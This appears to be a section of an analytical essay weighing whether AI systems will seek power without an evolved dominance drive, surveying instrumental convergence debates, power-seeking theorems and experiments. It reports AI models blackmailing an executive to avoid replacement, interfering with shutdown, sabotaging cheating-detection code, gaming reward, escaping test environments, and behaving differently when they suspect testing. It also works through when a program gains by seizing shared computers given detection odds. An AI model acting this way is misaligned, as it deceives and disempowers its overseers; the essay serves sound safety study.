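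If this is right, the drive substitutes for foresight, and a planner with enough foresight could seek control without the drive, by working out what control is useful for. An expedition leader can similarly pack high-calorie food without craving it. The planner's behavior would differ somewhat from the hen's, because the hen's desire evolved to serve reproduction, while the planner would want control only where it served the planner's own goals. But the lack of a built-in drive would be weak evidence that the planner will not seek power, and that evidence would get weaker as the planner's foresight improved.

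The research on birds suggests a third explanation, that body and brain must switch together between care and competition. A male that stops feeding his chicks to fight needs several organs to change at once, and a hormone in the blood can reach them all. In the implant experiments on house sparrows and juncos, testosterone changed several traits at once, so its main function may be to coordinate such changes.

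Software has no chicks to feed and no muscles or testes to prepare for a fight, so it would not need a hormonal signal even if it competed constantly. The lack of one is therefore not evidence about its motives either way. The hormonal switch also turns competition down, so a planner without such a mechanism would lack a built-in signal to stop competing.

The need to switch body and brain together is the most convincing of these explanations for testosterone itself. It explains why the hormone affects so many parts of the body and why animals can still fight without it. It doesn't explain why the hypothalamus has circuits for attack. Both of the other explanations may be true of those circuits, because a hen may be unable to reason her way to a new motive and unable to see what rank would bring her. In that case, a capable planner would lack the hen's desire for rank but could still see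 its advantages.

### Different mechanisms for the same function

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 1, because the mechanism found in animals may not be the only possible one. In the Popular Science extract, Pinker compares the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles in flight, will swoop down and seize our cattle. He is right that jets have no appetite for cattle, but they do fly without feathers or flight muscles. A machine can therefore lack an animal's mechanism for doing something and still be able to do it. To find out whether it can, we have to examine how the machine works.

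Crickets and paper wasps compete without testosterone. A defender of the argument can answer that natural selection produced all the mechanisms behind such competition, so their chemical variety doesn't show that a drive for dominance could arise in any other way.

That is a fair answer, and it suggests a better version of premise 4: a drive for dominance is so specific that nothing will have it unless some process builds it. This version no longer depends on any hormone or circuit. But it makes premise 3 more important, because training or commercial competition might also build such drives. The Lifeboat Foundation has posted the abstract of a talk by Maarten Boudry on whether market competition could build them. The next section considers that possibility.

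### Byrnes on built-in social drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, makes the most detailed case that social drives must be built in. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and starts life with essentially random settings. Byrnes estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the human brain. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify much of what it does. It sends the learning subsystem signals that make some experiences rewarding and others unpleasant.

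These signals work roughly like the reward function in reinforcement learning, in which an AI program learns to do whatever earns a high score. The same learning program can become good at chess or at Go, depending on what its programmers reward. Byrnes thinks that squirrels and people similarly learn to want different things largely because their steering subsystems reward different things. On this account, premises 1 and 2 are both roughly right, because general learning machinery provides most of an animal's intelligence and separate machinery shapes what the animal cares about.

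Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by a researcher who proposed a related idea in 2016, calls Byrnes's work "a remarkable synthesis". Some anatomical evidence fits Byrnes's account. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of cell types, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. One would expect this if the deep regions contained many separate inborn reactions and the cortex repeated a general design.

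Byrnes also explains why a drive for status would be hard to build. People learn what a promotion or a good reputation is, and genes can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent these ideas, so inborn circuits have to respond to simpler signals. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when it detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which may be a bird of prey. Byrnes therefore doubts that people have an innate drive for status itself. He thinks they have something more like a drive to feel liked or admired, which simpler reactions produce in a way he can so far only sketch.

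If such drives need this much special machinery, an AI system is unlikely to acquire the human version by accident. This argument supports the modest conclusion better than anything in the research on testosterone does. But it is a theory, and some of Byrnes's critics think a few general motives, such as curiosity and a wish to influence one's surroundings, explain most human ambition. If they are right, an AI system would need much less special machinery to become ambitious.

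Byrnes's main evidence that intelligence and social motives are separate also has limits. He points out that people with psychopathic traits can be very intelligent and make elaborate plans while feeling little guilt or compassion. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require the usual social drives, but it gives little reason to think that someone without those drives would leave other people alone, because people with psychopathic traits often enjoy manipulating others.

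Byrnes does not share LeCun's optimism. He argues in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that compassion and a sense of justice depend on the same inborn machinery as spite, so an AI that lacks human drives by default would lack the kind ones too. He expects a capable AI of this sort to try to escape human control, whether or not it cared about rank, because being in control would help it reach its goals. LeCun's main guardrails, submission and empathy, are social drives that engineers would have to build, and Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how to build them.

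## Other routes by which an AI system could come to seek power

Premise 3 of the argument in the previous section, that AI systems lack the evolved mechanism for dominance, is true. But the conclusion that they will not seek power also requires that nothing else leads them to seek it. A system might seek control because control helps with a task, because it learned from human writing to act like people who want control, or because its training rewarded behaviour that led to control.

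These explanations predict different behaviour. A system that seeks control as a means to another goal should stop when control no longer helps it reach that goal. A system that is playing a role should behave differently when the prompt suggests a different role. A system with a lasting drive for control should keep seeking it in both cases. Few experiments on AI systems have tried to distinguish the three.

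### Fetching the coffee

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would try to keep running and gather resources unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, known as instrumental convergence, in 2012. He expected many intelligent agents to pursue survival, resources and better technology because these help with a very wide range of final goals. Tarsney (2025) suggests in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many if not all of the proposed convergent goals are forms of power-seeking.

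LeCun encountered this argument as soon as he shared his Scientific American article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If there is any chance that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that incapacitates that person, the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

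Suppose a program must finish a weather forecast by six in the morning, on computers it shares with other users. It scores 1 if the forecast is ready and 0 if it isn't. With its normal share of the computers, it has a 90% chance of finishing. If it takes over the system that allocates them, the chance rises to 99%, unless the operators notice and shut it down. If they have a 20% chance of noticing, the program's chance of finishing after a takeover is 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.79, so it does better to leave the system alone. If they have only a 5% chance of noticing, the figure is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94, and it does better to take over. When the chance of being noticed is below about 9%, the program gains by controlling computers that other users need, even though it has no use for them after six o'clock and ruling the other users is not one of its goals.

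Zador's main objection corresponds to the 20% case. He argued that a robot that kills people takes a considerable risk, because people will retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. This is a good reason to expect weak systems to behave, but it becomes weaker as systems get better at avoiding detection. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

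LeCun wrote that the coffee robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without protective terms. In the forecast example, such a term could subtract 0.05 for taking over the allocation system, which would lower the score from 0.94 to 0.89, below the 0.90 for leaving it alone. But the program might instead trick other users into cancelling their jobs, which that penalty doesn't cover. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a goal, and wanted people to be able to update goals whenever problems appeared. That would work well if the system allowed the update, but the forecast program would have a reason to resist any change that made it less likely to finish.

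LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks when it saw the side effects. Russell took the same case as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong goal. Both were right that Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it, but they disagreed about whether people will always get the chance to correct such mistakes. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. He also worried that somebody greedy or careless would release a dangerous system even if others knew how to build a safe one.

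LeCun argued that instrumental goals motivate behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate too. But orangutans have little to gain from rank, so they have little instrumental reason to seek it. People have no drive to file tax returns, an example from Bostrom, yet they file them to avoid trouble. For a planner, an instrumental goal matters exactly as much as it contributes to the final goal.

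### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace such examples with a proof. They cite LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that the worry comes from treating machines as if they were human. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. They measure the power of a state by how much reward an agent that acts perfectly could collect from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

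POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent cannot affect. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. If an agent can choose between two states to stay in, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

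The theorem rests on counting. If an agent can either shut down or settle in one of two rooms, there are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other four. With 99 rooms, avoiding shutdown is best in 99% of cases. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments that meet certain conditions of symmetry. If one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options behind another choice, at least as many assignments of rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In Pac-Man, for example, most sets of rewards make it best to avoid the ghosts, including sets unrelated to the game's score.

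This is a good answer to the claim that a machine would need a survival instinct to avoid being switched off, but a much weaker guide to what real systems will do. The proof covers perfect behaviour in finite models, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents behaving this way would gather resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that trained systems rarely behave perfectly in complex environments, and that designers try to choose good rewards rather than pick them at random. Turner later called the focus on perfect behaviour misleading and, with Prasad Tadepalli, proved related results that do not assume it.

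### How much power, and at what cost?

Even if power is useful for most goals, an agent may not pursue it, and an agent that does pursue some may stop far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that those who defend the worry about power-seeking AI conflate three claims: that power is useful, that an agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a state can seek power without trying to destroy every competitor.

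Thorstad objects to the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most sets of rewards would now favour Dreamland, so engineers could make agents safe just by adding it. If one replies that a sophisticated agent would notice that all these states are much alike, then we can no longer predict what an agent will do from the number of states, in Dreamland or anywhere else.

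He also objects that reassigning rewards describes agents with other goals, which may have little to do with the actual agent. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but a decent man's upbringing makes him unlikely to want to harm her. Similarly, training does not choose an AI system's goals at random.

I find this objection convincing against the theorem, but it makes safety depend on how well training works. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about that, because language models understand moral reasons. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is stronger evidence about how the model judges a plan when asked than about how a model behaves when carrying out a plan of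 its own.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow questions whether even agents with random desires would converge on seeking power. A machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding resources. Gallow finds that random desires do favour choices that leave less to chance, keep the agent's desires unchanged or allow more choices later. An agent that can take one prize today or wait to choose among nine others will probably wait, because there is only a one in ten chance that it likes today's prize best. But the option that allows more choices later is not always safer, since an agent offered repeated rounds of Russian roulette gets more choices by playing than by stopping. Critics have replied that Gallow's one-off decisions leave out the main reason to gather resources, which is to be better placed for later decisions.

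Tarsney takes a position between the two sides. He shows that power is a convergent goal in a general model of decisions, but that we often cannot say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. A law degree and a fleet of lorries, for example, are useful for different things. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer if the agent could gain nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal. The theory is therefore more informative about systems that nobody could safely test than about today's systems doing ordinary jobs.

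### Imitating people who want power

Language models are first trained to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of ambition and rivalry and includes many stories about machines that seize control. Byrnes's argument that human social drives need special machinery is weaker for these models. Their training rewards them for reproducing what people with those drives wrote, so they would not have to develop the drives by accident.

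In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In some answers it wrote that AI should enslave humans, although nobody had trained it to talk about domination. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a computer security class. A likely explanation is that writing secretly harmful code fits a villainous character familiar from human writing, and that the training led the model to adopt the character's other traits.

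The change persisted across many unrelated questions, so the model was doing more than playing a role suggested by one prompt. But the model only answered questions, which does not show that it would work to gain power or give anything up for it.

Tests that let models act have produced results that are more worrying and harder to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, where they could read and send emails. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had left the models few other ways to avoid replacement and had put the compromising emails where they would find them.

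Some models may have been role-playing. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the simplest version of the role-play explanation, which predicts more blackmail when the model thinks the scenario is fictional. It doesn't rule out role-play, because a model can also imitate a cornered character when it believes the situation is real. Anthropic later blamed the behaviour largely on internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on survival, and reported that its newer models no longer blackmailed anyone in this test. If that diagnosis is right, imitation can lead a model to resist replacement, and further training can remove that resistance, at least in the situations that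 the test covers.

Another Anthropic experiment, from 2026, more closely resembles the hormone studies. The researchers found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to 171 emotion words. An early version of the model blackmailed in 22% of runs of a similar test. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. Like studies that administer hormones, the experiment changed an internal state directly, so it shows that the state affected behaviour. It does not show that the model felt anything. It also does not reveal a drive for power, because the pattern changed how readily the model took a harmful step that the situation already gave it a reason to take. Testosterone seems to affect male birds in roughly the same way.

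### Learning that control pays

After learning from text, AI models practise tasks through reinforcement learning. This is similar to how a California mouse learns from winning a fight, except that engineers choose the reward. This training could teach a system to seek control if control often helps it earn reward.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned publicly of this danger in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in control, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the risk for the next year alone at about one in ten,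 according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Field (2026) describes the worry in *'Sock puppets'* as being that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Christiano's definition of a takeover does not mention a desire to dominate, so the lack of a dominance drive does not rebut his argument. But his estimates are one expert's judgement, and other experts, including LeCun, think a takeover is very unlikely. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano said that better graders and fixes for cheating would help for the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

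Models learn to game their scores, and although cheating on a test is far from seeking control, a 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests one connection between them. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat at coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the program in 12% of runs. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

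The reward was similar in both cases, so reward alone cannot explain the sabotage. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of character cheats, as in the experiment with flawed code. Reward and imitation may therefore work together. The researchers had planted the documents and chosen tasks that were easy to cheat at, so the 12% figure is not an estimate of how common such sabotage is in ordinary models.

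In other cases, power-seeking looks more like a means of finishing a task. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had OpenAI's model o3 solve a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then repeated the test with an instruction that put the shutdown ahead of finishing the problems, and the interference stopped. They think the model had conflicting orders and gave priority to the task. A strong survival drive should not vanish when someone clarifies an instruction. Palisade later found that some models interfered even under explicit instructions, so unclear instructions do not explain every case.

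The most serious incidents happened outside such staged scenarios. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. LeCun's explanation, that such agents were only doing what people had asked, may well be correct, but it supports Russell's point from 2019, because agents that break into other people's computers to help with an assigned task are gaining control without any drive for it. To show a drive, investigators would need evidence that agents kept such access after it stopped helping.

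Training could also lead a system to seek power for its own sake, even if power was at first only a means to reward. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a simple game. Later, in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had always led to reward during training, so the agent had come to pursue them for their own sake. A system that regularly scored better after gaining access, money or influence might come to pursue those in the same way, like the hen that wants a higher rank without knowing what rank will bring her. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that models trained on a wide range of material can easily explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Broad training probably makes this kind of error rarer, but it helps less if control is useful in nearly all the tasks, because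 the system then has few chances to learn that control is only a means.

### Reading a motive from behaviour

Biologists have faced a similar problem for decades, because an attack looks much the same whether it comes from a wish for rank, from fear or from a stimulated patch of hypothalamus. The mice that worked for access to a weaker male gave better evidence, because nothing else required them to fight. An equivalent test would offer an AI system control that did not help with its task and would lower its score somewhat. The wording would vary so that the system could not take its answer from a familiar story. If the system kept choosing control in many such settings despite the lower score, a lasting drive would be the most natural explanation.

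AI systems are easier to study than mice in some respects. Researchers can run the same model a thousand times, change one sentence between runs and alter its internal activity directly. But a model, unlike a mouse, may know what the experimenter is looking for. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning in Toronto that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. A model might therefore seem more dangerous than it is, because it plays the villain that a dramatic scenario seems to call for, or safer than it is, because it behaves well only while it thinks it is being tested.
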